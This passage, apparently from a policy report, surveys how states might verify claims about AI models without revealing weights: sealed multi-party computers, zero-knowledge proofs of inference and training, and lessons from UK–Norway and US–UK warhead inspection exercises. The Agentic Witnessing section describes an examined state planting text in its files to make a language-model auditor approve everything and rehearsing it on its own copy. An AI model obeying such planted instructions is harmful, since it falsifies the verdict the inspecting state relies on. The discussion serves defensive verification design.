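In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated the protections of commercial TEEs and extracted secrets. According to *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), a fix requires changes to the hardware inside the processor that encrypts memory, and machines in closely guarded places, such as cloud companies' data centers, are harder to attack this way.

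That is reassuring for a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company's guards. In an inspection, though, the machine would probably be in the examined state's building, where the guards work for one of the two parties the machine is supposed to be secure against. Guards from both sides could watch it together, but then most of the protection would come from the guards rather than the chip.

### Hardware simple enough to inspect

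Nuclear laboratories tried the opposite approach, using computers so simple that both sides could check them, such as the UK–Norway system with its assembly-code software and the purpose-built computer in CIVET. Physicists at Princeton University went further and built a prototype warhead barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The processor's designers are very unlikely to have planned a back door for an inspection that nobody had yet imagined. The chip also has only a few thousand transistors, so an engineer can compare it with its published design.

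A processor like this can compare two numbers and turn on a lamp, but it can't run a large model. The 6502 can address 64 kilobytes of memory at a time, and the 800 gigabytes of active weights in the scenario would fill that about 12 million times. Producing one token takes about two operations per active weight, or 8 × 10^11 operations. At a million operations a second, which is generous for this chip, one token would take more than nine days.

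Newer hardware does not solve the problem, because the features that make it fast also make it hard to check. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely minimal chips.

Cankaya suggests splitting the work between a small, simple device that has been carefully checked and a fast, ordinary AI accelerator. The device gives the accelerator the prompt and weights but withholds the output that the examined state claims to have produced. The accelerator does the calculation, and the device compares the result with the claimed output. Even a sabotaged accelerator can't fake a match, because it never receives the claimed output. This protects the accuracy of the answer but not the secrecy of the weights, which are still on a machine that nobody has fully checked.

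### One machine for each party

In the design in Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each side brings a computer that it trusts and a third party brings another, so the two sides don't need a computer that they both trust. The three computers come from different supply chains and run different software. They sit in a sealed room inside the examined state's data center and may take up no more than three server racks in total.

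The only components both sides have to trust are simple optical ones. A fiber splitter, for instance, copies a light signal using fused strands of glass. It contains no electronics that could hide a program, and either side can remove one at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

Before any inspection, devices on the data center's network record hashes of the traffic, while the examined state keeps the traffic itself. An inspection then goes as follows:

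1. The inspecting state names the hashes it wants to check. Its request enters the room on a link that carries light only inward, and the examined state monitors the link for any signal going the other way.
2. The examined state supplies the data behind those hashes, together with the weights and settings needed for a replay. Splitters send identical copies to all three machines.
3. Each machine separately checks the data against the hashes, repeats the calculation, and decides whether the work complied with the agreement.
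4. The machines compare their verdicts and release an answer only if they agree.
5. The answer leaves through a device that belongs to the examined state. The device converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes any message hidden in the light itself.
6. Splitters show the outgoing signal to both parties and return a copy to the machine that sent it, so the inspecting state can check that the examined state's device did not alter the answer.

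A run can end in four ways:

| What happens | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| The data is missing or does not match its hash | The examined state has failed the check |
| The replay does not reproduce the recorded output | The parties investigate whether the cause was a false record or a technical fault |
| The machines disagree | No answer leaves the room, and the parties investigate |
| The machines agree | Both parties receive the same short answer |

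To obtain a false pass, the examined state would have to corrupt both machines that it didn't supply. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting each one and their weaknesses are unrelated, its chance of corrupting both is 1 in 10,000. But if both machines contain the same flawed chip, that chance could be close to 1 in 100. The protection therefore depends on real differences between the machines, which are hard to achieve when few companies make AI accelerators. One earlier project that Cankaya cites proposed comparing results from different processors but tested the idea with 30 identical processors on a single chip.

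The requirement that all machines agree protects secrets better than it exposes violations. A state that has broken the agreement could program its own machine to report a pass every time. The other two would report a fail, and no answer would leave the room. The inspecting state would see only a deadlock, which a broken power supply could also cause. If two votes out of three were enough, the examined state could not block a fail, but it would have to worry that the inspecting state and the third party could together release an answer that contradicted its own machine's result.

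Cankaya argues that a violator can't cause deadlocks often, because each one leads to an investigation and a state that wants to cheat also wants to avoid attention. This seems right for a system that checks millions of small pieces of work, where one deadlock in a thousand would reveal little and ten in a row would be alarming. The argument is less convincing for a single suspicious model, because the violator might need only one deadlock.

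Nobody has tested the whole design. Cankaya calls it version 0.2 of a working draft, describes its analysis of possible attacks as underdeveloped, and invites experts to point out mistakes. Open questions include how to install and power the machines without opening a new route for leaks. Other researchers have built individual parts. One group made a prototype of a small device that checks a processor's work before releasing its output. The device's hardware design takes only 3,543 lines of code.

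### Adapting the design to examine weights

Cankaya's design is meant for auditing what computers do, not for examining finished models. Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training compute, would not be enough to prevent secret AI development, and so wants a record of every calculation. The sealed room could still be used for a forensic examination, but several things would have to change.

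Sampling would help much less in a forensic examination than in an audit of millions of requests, where auditors can check a few thousand and draw a conclusion about the rest. A forensic examination concerns one model, so all three machines would need the complete file. Examining more of the file would not remove the method's own error.

Comparing verdicts would also be harder, because an estimate of training compute depends on the method, while an exact replay has one right answer. Suppose two machines used different methods, each with the factor-of-two error from the earlier example, and their errors were independent. Each would catch a tenfold breach 84 percent of the time, so they would disagree in about 27 percent of such cases (2 × 0.84 × 0.16). In those cases, no answer would leave the room. The parties would probably have to agree on one method and write separate programs for it,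 as Norway and the United Kingdom did for plutonium. The programs should then give the same verdict, but they would share any flaw in the method.

Withholding the claimed output would not work either. That method works in a replay because the small device has the expected result to compare against. In a forensic examination, nobody knows the true compute, so a sabotaged accelerator could return any plausible number. Examiners could mix in reference models with known histories and check whether the accelerator returns the correct results for them, but no certified reference models exist yet.

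A hash recorded by a network device shows that the data existed at a certain time. A weight file that the state hands over on the day of the inspection has no such record, so the examiners would first need the replay check to show that it is the model in use. They could then run the forensic analysis in the same room, on a file with the same hash.

The inspecting state's machine now holds a copy of the weights. Cankaya describes a way to clear a computer's memory that could let the inspecting state take the machine home. The operator fills all of the memory with random data, and the other side asks for randomly chosen pieces under a tight deadline. A computer that had kept anything else would not have room for all the random data. For a group of AI servers, this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives, though researchers don't yet know how to deal with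 the hidden spare capacity in those drives. But wiping the memory would also erase any malicious software the examined state had planted there, which the inspecting state would want to look for.

### A language model as the inspector

Some of the evidence in an examination would not be numerical. If a state submits training records in its defense, someone has to read the code, logs and notes and judge whether they describe a real training run. A human inspector would remember their contents. Antony Rowstron of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, proposes a system called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model does this job and retains nothing afterwards.

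The system has three software agents. The Prover belongs to the owner of the private files, and the Verifier belongs to the party with the questions. The Auditor is a language model agent that runs inside a TEE and can list, read and search the files. The Verifier sends the Auditor one question at a time and receives True, False, Unsure or Error in reply. A simple filter blocks anything else, so the Verifier never sees the Auditor's reasoning.

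The Prover hashes every file before the session begins, and the Auditor stops if a file no longer matches its hash. Both keep and sign a running hash of everything they exchange. The full reasoning goes into a report that only the owner of the files can decrypt, for use in a later dispute. The limit on questions caps the leak at about 80 bits per session, and the owner can also limit how many times the Auditor looks at the files for each question.

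Rowstron tested a prototype on the public code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The Verifier broke five broad questions about each paper, such as whether the code implements what the paper describes, into smaller ones for the Auditor. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. The system found that the code matched the paper for 18 of the 21 papers and that there was good evidence for the published results in 19. Rowstron checked the five negative findings by hand, and they appeared to be correct. When Rowstron gave the Verifier the wrong paper, it never found a match or good evidence for the published results.

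The remaining three questions concerned the quality of the code, so the wrong paper should have made no difference, but 18 of the 63 answers (29 percent) changed. (Rowstron reports less than 20 percent, which seems to count the answers to all five questions.) Many of the questions were matters of judgment, and Rowstron considers the changed answers borderline. But one question was whether the code implements its cryptography correctly, and the system's answer switched between yes and no for five of the 21 projects. In another case, the system rated a project complete and tested, but a second AI tool with full access found that the source files were empty shells.

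A wrong answer of this kind would be serious in questions between states. The system did well at telling a matching paper from an unrelated one, but that is a fairly easy test. A state with something to hide would submit records that were true except in a few important places. The most relevant result came by accident. An early draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on the number of questions before anyone had programmed them, and the Auditor detected that they were missing from the code.

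The prototype also offered less secrecy than the design is meant to provide. Rowstron's computer had no TEE, so the software only imitated one. The Auditor sent material from the files to Google's Gemini model for analysis, which no government would allow with the records of a secret training run. Running a smaller model inside the TEE would avoid this, but Rowstron expects a smaller model to perform worse. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions in total, so a single session with the suggested limit would have ended before they were complete.

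An examined state could also plant instructions in its files that tell the Auditor to approve everything. Rowstron concedes that the system can't keep such text out, since the Auditor has to read the files. Instead, the system relies on the files and the signed record to preserve evidence of the attempt. That could deter a company that might later face a court, but a state may have little to fear from evidence that only it can decrypt. Both sides also need to review the Auditor's software beforehand, so the examined state could test planted text on its own copy until something worked.

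Cankaya suggests that the software could run in the sealed room instead of a TEE, so the parties would not depend on a chip manufacturer. They would then have to choose which language model to run on each machine. If every machine ran the same model with exactly reproducible arithmetic, the verdicts would match, but text that misled one machine would mislead all of them. Different models would be harder to mislead together, but they would often give different verdicts on borderline questions, and each mismatch would stop the answer from leaving the room.

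## Proving a claim without showing the model

When two states share a computer, the weights sit on a machine that at least one of them cannot fully check. A zero-knowledge proof makes the shared computer unnecessary. The examined state runs the agreed test on its own hardware and sends the inspecting state the answer and a mathematical proof that it is correct. The inspecting state checks the proof on its own hardware and never receives the weights.

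Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties that such a proof must have. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the examined state follows the procedure, the inspecting state will accept the proof. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the examined state can't get a proof accepted, except by extraordinary luck. Zero knowledge means that the inspecting state learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

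### Neutron counts that cancel out

Physicists have applied the idea to warheads, using neutrons instead of mathematics. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston objected that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to authenticate and certify. They looked for a measurement that never records the secret, and published a full protocol in 2014.

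The inspectors beam neutrons through the item at an array of detectors. The number that reaches each detector depends on the material in the way, so the pattern of counts is a rough picture of the warhead's interior. The detectors are tubes of gel, with no electronics, in which energetic neutrons leave visible bubbles. The bubbles stay in place, so a detector can start an inspection with some already in it.

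Before the inspection, the host privately preloads each detector with the difference between a target count and the count that a reference item would produce there. Both sides accept the reference item as genuine. Suppose the target is 10,000 and the reference item gives 3,800 counts in one detector. The host preloads that detector with 6,200, and a matching item adds 3,800, for a total of 10,000. In a detector where the reference item gives 1,500, the host preloads 8,500, and the total is again 10,000. If the inspected item matches, the inspectors see the same total in every detector, whatever the design of the warhead.

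A substitute that gives 4,300 counts instead of 3,800 brings the first detector to 10,500, which is 500 above the expected 10,000. Neutron counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected count, or 100 here. The substitute overshoots by about five standard deviations, and chance alone would produce an excess that large only about once in 3.5 million measurements. Lower counts make the test weaker. Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented simulations with a maximum count of 5,000. With that as the target and the other figures halved, the substitute would overshoot by only 3.5 standard deviations.

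The preload has to vary by chance too. If it were exactly 6,200 every time, only the item's 3,800 counts would fluctuate, and the totals would have a standard deviation of about 62 instead of 100. An inspector who repeated the measurement could calculate the secret count from this narrower spread. Using a real neutron source for the preload solves the problem, because the total then fluctuates as any count of 10,000 would.

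A dishonest host could tailor the preload to the substitute, since 5,700 plus 4,300 also makes 10,000. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference item and which on the item under test. If the tailored set goes to the reference item, the total is 9,500 instead of 10,000, and the inspectors detect the cheating. The host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 3 percent chance over five rounds.

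The protocol protects secret information only if the item matches. If it doesn't, the excess of 500 equals the difference between two secret counts, plus or minus noise. That leak may be acceptable when the host is cheating, but an honest host who placed a genuine warhead slightly off center would also reveal part of its design.

In a follow-up, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston acknowledged that they still had to demonstrate a practical system. In September 2014, specialists worked through the protocol in a tabletop exercise at Sandia National Laboratories, which Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) summarize in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues later succeeded in comparing objects in a laboratory without revealing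 sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. This supports the physics of the method, but the method, like any template system, would still depend on a genuine reference warhead.

### A proof about committed weights

For a model, the secret is the weights, and the examined state would prove a statement of this form:

there are weights W such that Commit(W) = C and T(W) = pass

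C is the commitment and T is the agreed forensic test. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. Both states agree on T, written out as exact arithmetic.
2. The examined state publishes the commitment C.
3. The inspecting state supplies any texts or random numbers that the test requires.
4. The examined state runs the test and generates the proof.
5. The inspecting state checks the proof against C. Any other member state can check the same proof.

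The second step has to come before the third, or the state being examined could adjust the weights to suit the challenge. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) uses this order so that a developer can't tune its model to an auditor's questions.

It may seem impossible to check a huge calculation without repeating it. Many systems rely on a method called sumcheck, which works on large sums such as the ones that make up a matrix multiplication. Suppose the examined state claims that four secret numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 5, add up to 11. These are the values of

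f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1. The examined state adds up f over both values of y and sends the result, the line g(x) = 3 + 5x. The inspecting state confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random value for x, say 4, and gets g(4) = 23.

The examined state must now justify the 23, so it sends f with x fixed at 4, which is h(y) = 9 + 5y. The inspecting state confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 9 + 14 = 23, picks another random value, say y = 7, and gets h(7) = 44. Finally, the examined state uses its commitment to prove that f(4, 7) is 44.

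If the examined state had falsely claimed a sum of 12, it would have needed a false line at the start, such as 3 + 6x. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random point (27 instead of 23 when x is 4). The examined state would then need a second false line to justify the 27, and the check against the commitment at the end would reveal the lie. Doubling the number of terms adds only one round, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

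Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime and choose the random points from an enormous range. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance that a false claim survives the interactive version of the proof at 2^-103, or about one in 10^31. For steps other than sums and products, such as exponentials, the systems use tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

Sumcheck alone is not zero-knowledge, because lines like g and h depend on the secret numbers. The examined state has to mask those lines with random values, much as the warhead's host hides a count under a preload. Sable omits the masks. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for open models.

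Even with the masks, the inspecting state learns the answer. If the test returned a number to six digits, the proof would confirm all six, so the limits on questions and on the precision of answers still apply. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time its prover takes could also reveal something about the weights. The remedy is again to release every proof after the same interval.

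### What proofs cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proofs take so much longer than the calculations they cover. AI chips are fast because they use rough 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, whereas a proof needs exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. In one system, proving a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

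zkLLM, the 2024 baseline, took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves a pass through the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds without a GPU.

The largest model so far is Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active per token. Anthropic released a prover for it, FlashProve, on November 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

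| System | Model | Text processed | Time on one machine | Picoseconds per active parameter and token | Hides weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 30.2 | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | Not stated | 21.8 s | – | Yes |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 0.56 | Yes |
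| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 0.69 | No |

In Solberg's comparison, FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from newer chips. It is still far slower than just running the model. Help Net Security reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times compared with ordinary software processing the same text.

If proving time kept growing in proportion to model size, FlashProve would take about 0.22 seconds per token for the scenario's model, which has 400 billion active parameters. Proving a forensic test that ran a million tokens through the model would take one GPU about 62 hours and cost about $125 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. At zkLLM's rate, it would have taken 140 days. A prover for a model this size would probably need several chips and a lot of memory, but cost no longer looks like the main obstacle to proving a single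 test.

Some forensic tests, such as the ancestry test by Zhu and colleagues, need less arithmetic than that. With 400 billion weights and 99 shuffled copies, one pass over every copy takes about 4 × 10^13 multiplications in total, compared with 1.6 × 10^15 to run 4,096 tokens through the model. With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 1 percent, so a stronger result would require more copies. If the comparison is a simple distance between two sets of weights, it is the kind of sum that sumcheck handles well. But the provers in the table handle text generation, and someone would still have to write the ancestry test in a form they can prove.

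Faster methods keep less of the model secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own protocol committed to the same kind of calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client could check the result in 12 milliseconds. The protocol reveals only the values and weights along particular paths through the network. A model's maker might accept this for an occasional audit, but each new path would reveal more weights.

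### Hiding the architecture

Standard systems hide the weights but publish the architecture, which an examined state may also want to protect. In the protocol by Liang and colleagues, the two parties agree on the architecture at the start. FlashProve doesn't hide it either, according to Infobae. The inspecting state has to know which calculation the proof is about, and a list of every multiplication in a model describes its architecture. Even the length of a proof can reveal something about the size of a weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns has 2^26 entries, so a sumcheck over all of them takes 26 rounds.

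One solution is to commit to the architecture as well. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for convolutional networks, which mainly process images. The prover commits to a description of the network and proves both that the description is valid and that the calculation follows it. The checker doesn't learn the number or order of the layers or how they connect. In tests on VGG16, an image classifier, the prover took 30 percent longer than in the best existing system, which reveals the architecture.

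That overhead is small, but VGG16 has only about 138 million parameters and none of the attention or expert layers of a modern language model. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient way to encode a hidden architecture and claims that it scales to networks with up to a billion parameters. The scenario's model is at least 400 times that size.

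*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to hide the depth, width and expert layout of commercial language models and to publish only upper limits on their size. However, the preprint leaves hiding across different architectures to future work, and for models without expert layers, the published profile still reveals their rough dimensions.

An agreement could also specify a standard outline larger than any likely model and have every maker pad its model with zeros to fit. But padding a model to twice its width would roughly quadruple the size of its weight matrices, so the proof would take about four times as much computation. Coarse size classes might be a reasonable compromise, particularly for a model that outsiders can query, since they can already roughly estimate its width.

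### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of the whole training run would be more direct evidence of the compute used than any test on the finished weights. If the examined state proved that training started from random numbers and reached the committed weights in a certain number of steps, the inspecting state could add up the operations.

Such proofs exist only for small networks and for fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16. Xia and colleagues report newer figures for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running it.

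At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so proving the whole run at a thousandfold overhead would cost $140 billion. Even if training had the 72-fold overhead of FlashProve, the proof would cost $10 billion.

Proving a random sample of steps would take much less computation, but it is a poor way to catch cheating. Suppose a run has a million steps and the examined state must prove 300 of them. That sample would very likely expose a state that had falsified 5 percent of the steps. But a cheater needs to falsify only the step at which it replaces the weights with better ones that it trained in secret, and the sample would include that step 0.03 percent of the time. The examined state could also be required to prove that no step changed the weights by more than a small amount, which should take far less work than proving the training itself. It would still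 need to have committed to the weights at every step during the run.

Liang and colleagues describe *zkLLMPoT* as a proof of training, but it shows only how well the finished model scores on texts that an auditor picks after the maker has committed to the weights. This avoids the computation needed to prove the training itself, so the work doesn't grow with the length of the training run. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, and less than half a second to check.

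The score is weak evidence of how much compute was used in training, because an efficient maker can reach the same score with much less compute. The method is more promising for questions about training data. The auditor can choose a particular document, and an unusually good score on it suggests that the model memorized it during training. Inspectors could use this to test whether the examined state left a data source out of its records.

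### What remains unproven

A valid proof shows that the agreed program gave the stated answer when run on the committed weights. It does not show that the program measures training compute accurately. A violator that passed because of measurement error, or because it had erased the traces of training, could still generate a valid proof of the pass.

The inspecting state also has to trust its own checking software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol has all three properties. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, according to Help Net Security. States could reduce this risk by writing their own checkers, which is much easier than building a computer that a rival will trust.

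These provers mostly work on an integer version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 matches the original's choice of next token 86.3 percent of the time. Rounding to integers might also destroy faint evidence, such as the very small values in the vocabulary rows for tokens that never occurred in training. An agreement should probably require forensic tests to use the original weights, even if the proof then takes more computation.

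A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the one in use (the initialization problem). Systems like FlashProve could in principle expose a substitute by linking the deployed system's text to the commitment, but the integer version of the model can prefer different tokens. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the integer model's preferred token at every position. Song's design works with the deployed arithmetic, but at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every response and still pass. For now, replaying sampled outputs is probably the more practical way to link a commitment to a deployed model, though it again requires a computer that holds the weights.

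## How states and inspectors have treated limited results

A limited answer achieves nothing if the inspecting state's government does not believe it, even if the answer is correct and the examined state can prove it. No government has yet had to decide whether to believe such an answer about an AI model. The nearest evidence comes from exercises in which officials, scientists and students played hosts and inspectors, and from treaties under which rival states measured each other's weapons. The exercises addressed the harder problem of verifying warheads themselves, which no treaty has yet provided for. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, from the Vienna research center VCDNP, describes a mock negotiation over how to do this.

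### Inspectors who knew too little

The UK–Norway project tested people as well as equipment. In its first two exercises, in 2008 and 2009, the planners told both teams to cooperate. They moved the third, in December 2010, to a site belonging to AWE, the British warhead laboratory, to see how realistic security would affect an inspection. British specialists played the hosts from Torland, a nuclear-armed country. The inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, were played by Norwegians, some of whom had been inspectors for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

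According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*, the planners told the host to put security first, to act as if inspections were new to it, and to wait for requests rather than volunteer information. The first day was for negotiation:

| What the inspectors wanted | What the host answered | Effect on the inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans of the building | No, because the layout was part of the site's security | The inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might divert material |
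| The construction and dimensions of the weapon's container | No construction details, and tight control of any measurement | They could not judge how well a seal or a radiation detector would work on it |
| Background radiation readings | Not yet, because readings might reveal what went on in the building | They had less to go on when planning a measurement |
| A trial of seals on the container | Yes, but the host would supply and apply them | They needed another way to check for tampering |

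On the second day, the host let in four inspectors at a time, for at most 75 minutes. The inspectors thought "the facility" meant the room with the container, but the host meant the whole building, so the 75 minutes included changing into protective clothing. The host kept the inspectors' notepads and gave them photocopies of the pages its security staff had cleared.

The inspectors saw the room and the container, which was the formal purpose of the visit, but had little confidence in what they had learned. They still didn't know how the building fitted into the dismantlement process. They also couldn't rule out that the host would fool a radiation detector installed there. Norway and the United Kingdom reported that the inspectors therefore did not develop a suitable inspection strategy.

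Any information barrier limits what inspectors learn from a measurement, but they need to know a good deal about the object before they can choose the measurement. In the AI scenario, a state might agree to a compute test and then refuse to disclose how many experts the model's router picks. Inspectors would then learn very little from a green lamp.

The seals went somewhat better. The host offered a selection of seals, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away to pull apart and analyze, while the host carried the other to the container in a clear plastic bag. Suppose the host had offered 20 seals and tampered with half of them. If the inspectors tested four, the chance of finding only genuine ones would be

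(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) × (7/17) ≈ 4 percent

But both teams lost sight of the second set at times, and a host could have swapped the seals then. Random selection would work for servers too, but with the same weakness. If each side picks from a batch of identical machines, someone has to watch the chosen machine until the model weights are loaded.

The UK–Norway Initiative concluded that a cooperative host helps an inspection and raises confidence. That is plausible, but the comparison with the earlier exercises does not isolate the effect of cooperation. The 2010 exercise also swapped the teams' roles, used a different site and added stricter safety rules, and its planners accepted from the start that the inspectors might not be fully satisfied with the outcome. Norway and the United Kingdom also drew the more useful lesson that, because a helpful host can become unhelpful, only clear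 procedures agreed by both sides can protect an inspection from such a change.

### Trust without evidence

The exercises left the two governments unsure what "high confidence" means when the host controls what the inspectors can see. Starting in 2013, they studied this with King's College London through six exercises for students from British, American, Russian, German, Egyptian and South African universities. The researchers defined confidence as a judgment based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation about the other side's motives. A state that trusts a partner completely may still have no means of noticing if the partner starts to cheat. A verification system should aim to make a state sure that it would catch any cheating, even by a rival it distrusts.

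The students received lectures, a briefing and written rules before they began, so that confusion about the game would not affect the results. The researchers collected the students' views through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and feedback during play. Allen, Bowen and colleagues presented some of the findings in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2016), and Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues gave a fuller account in their book *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018).

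*Brunts on Bowen and ElBahtimy and Hobbs and Moran* (Brunts, 2020), a review of the book by Bowen and colleagues, describes a scenario in which inspectors visit a dismantlement facility where there is a gap in the chain of custody, the record of where an item has been and who has had access to it. Nobody can observe what happened during the gap, so the two teams discuss its cause and negotiate over whether the inspectors can accept the explanation. Bowen and colleagues found that trust played a "subtle but powerful role" in these decisions, and warned against treating verification as a purely technical process.

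The evidence is qualitative and does not show how much trust in the machine affects a decision, but a simple calculation suggests that the effect could be large. In an earlier example, a minister who thought there was a 50 percent chance of a tenfold breach lowered her estimate to 14 percent after a pass, assuming that the machine had not been rigged. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a violator could have rigged it to pass everything, the probability that a violator passes rises from 16 percent to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.16, or about 41 percent. A pass then lowers her estimate only to 29 percent. Two governments that trust the machine to different degrees could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same pass.

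Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors who become familiar with their hosts may mistake trust in those people for confidence in the process. An AI secretariat would face the same risk if its staff worked with one company's engineers for years, so it might do well to rotate its staff.

### Allies who quarreled over equipment

The United States and the United Kingdom have practiced warhead inspections together since 2002. A 1958 agreement allows them to exchange classified nuclear information, so if a protective measure fails, only an ally learns the secret. Their scientists could therefore test methods on actual warheads, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control*.

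On the first visit, to Britain's Burghfield weapons plant, minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams started to compromise. The hosts had briefed selected staff and let them answer the visitors' questions in their own words. The staff revealed nothing sensitive, despite some searching questions. At the Pantex plant in Texas in 2006, the hosts prepared scripted answers, and the visitors initially wondered whether the people reading them out really worked there. Their confidence improved as the hosts provided more information. Scripting made a leak less likely, but it also removed the small details that help a listener judge whether someone is telling the truth, and a machine that can show only a red or green light provides none of them.

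In another test, held in California in 2005, scientists from both countries measured a set of objects and then received a declaration about each one, like those a state might make under a treaty. They had to agree on whether their measurements were consistent with the declaration, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive. They learned what each object was only afterwards. AI researchers could copy this design without a treaty and at modest cost. One team would train models with known amounts of compute and write true and false declarations about them, and another would try to tell which declarations were true. This would produce a measured error rate, which no compute test has yet.

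Three years later, two warheads went through a practice dismantlement at Burghfield without a working information barrier. Instead, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory saw everything and reported only the answer. Allies can accept this arrangement, but rivals would have to agree on who that person is.

The largest exercise ran from 2010 to 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) explains that the United States played Tachonia, which sent the monitors, and the United Kingdom played Avalonia, which was dismantling a warhead. The teams negotiated which instruments to use and then how to use them. After 18 months of preparation, the monitors oversaw the dismantlement of a realistic mock-up that contained real nuclear material and simulated explosives, but they could not watch the disassembly itself. *The 'Room within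 a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* describes the arrangement, in which cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals and radiation detectors formed a boundary around the work so that the monitors could check what went in and what came out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's account of how the monitors and hosts disagreed over equipment. The monitors did not expect to have to explain why they wanted to do a particular authentication task or why they rejected a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a mishandled check could lead the monitors to wrongly conclude that the host had broken the treaty. The monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive and controlling. When they rebuffed the questions, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

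Both positions were reasonable. An inspecting state that has to justify every test tells a potential cheater what it is looking for, while an examined state that has no say in the tests could fail the inspection because of someone else's mistake. The same dispute could easily arise over the sealed computers in an AI inspection, where one side's engineers would want to run unannounced tests on a machine that was about to receive the other side's weights. The teams in this exercise were close allies with nothing at stake, so rivals would probably find the dispute harder to resolve. But rivals might also expect trouble and write down in advance who may check what.

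### What role-play leaves out

Exercises are a good way to expose problems that look trivial on paper. In one, two teams lost part of an inspection to a question about what "facility" meant, which would have been hard to predict from a treaty text. Exercises can also show that a procedure is workable, as the dismantlement at Burghfield did.

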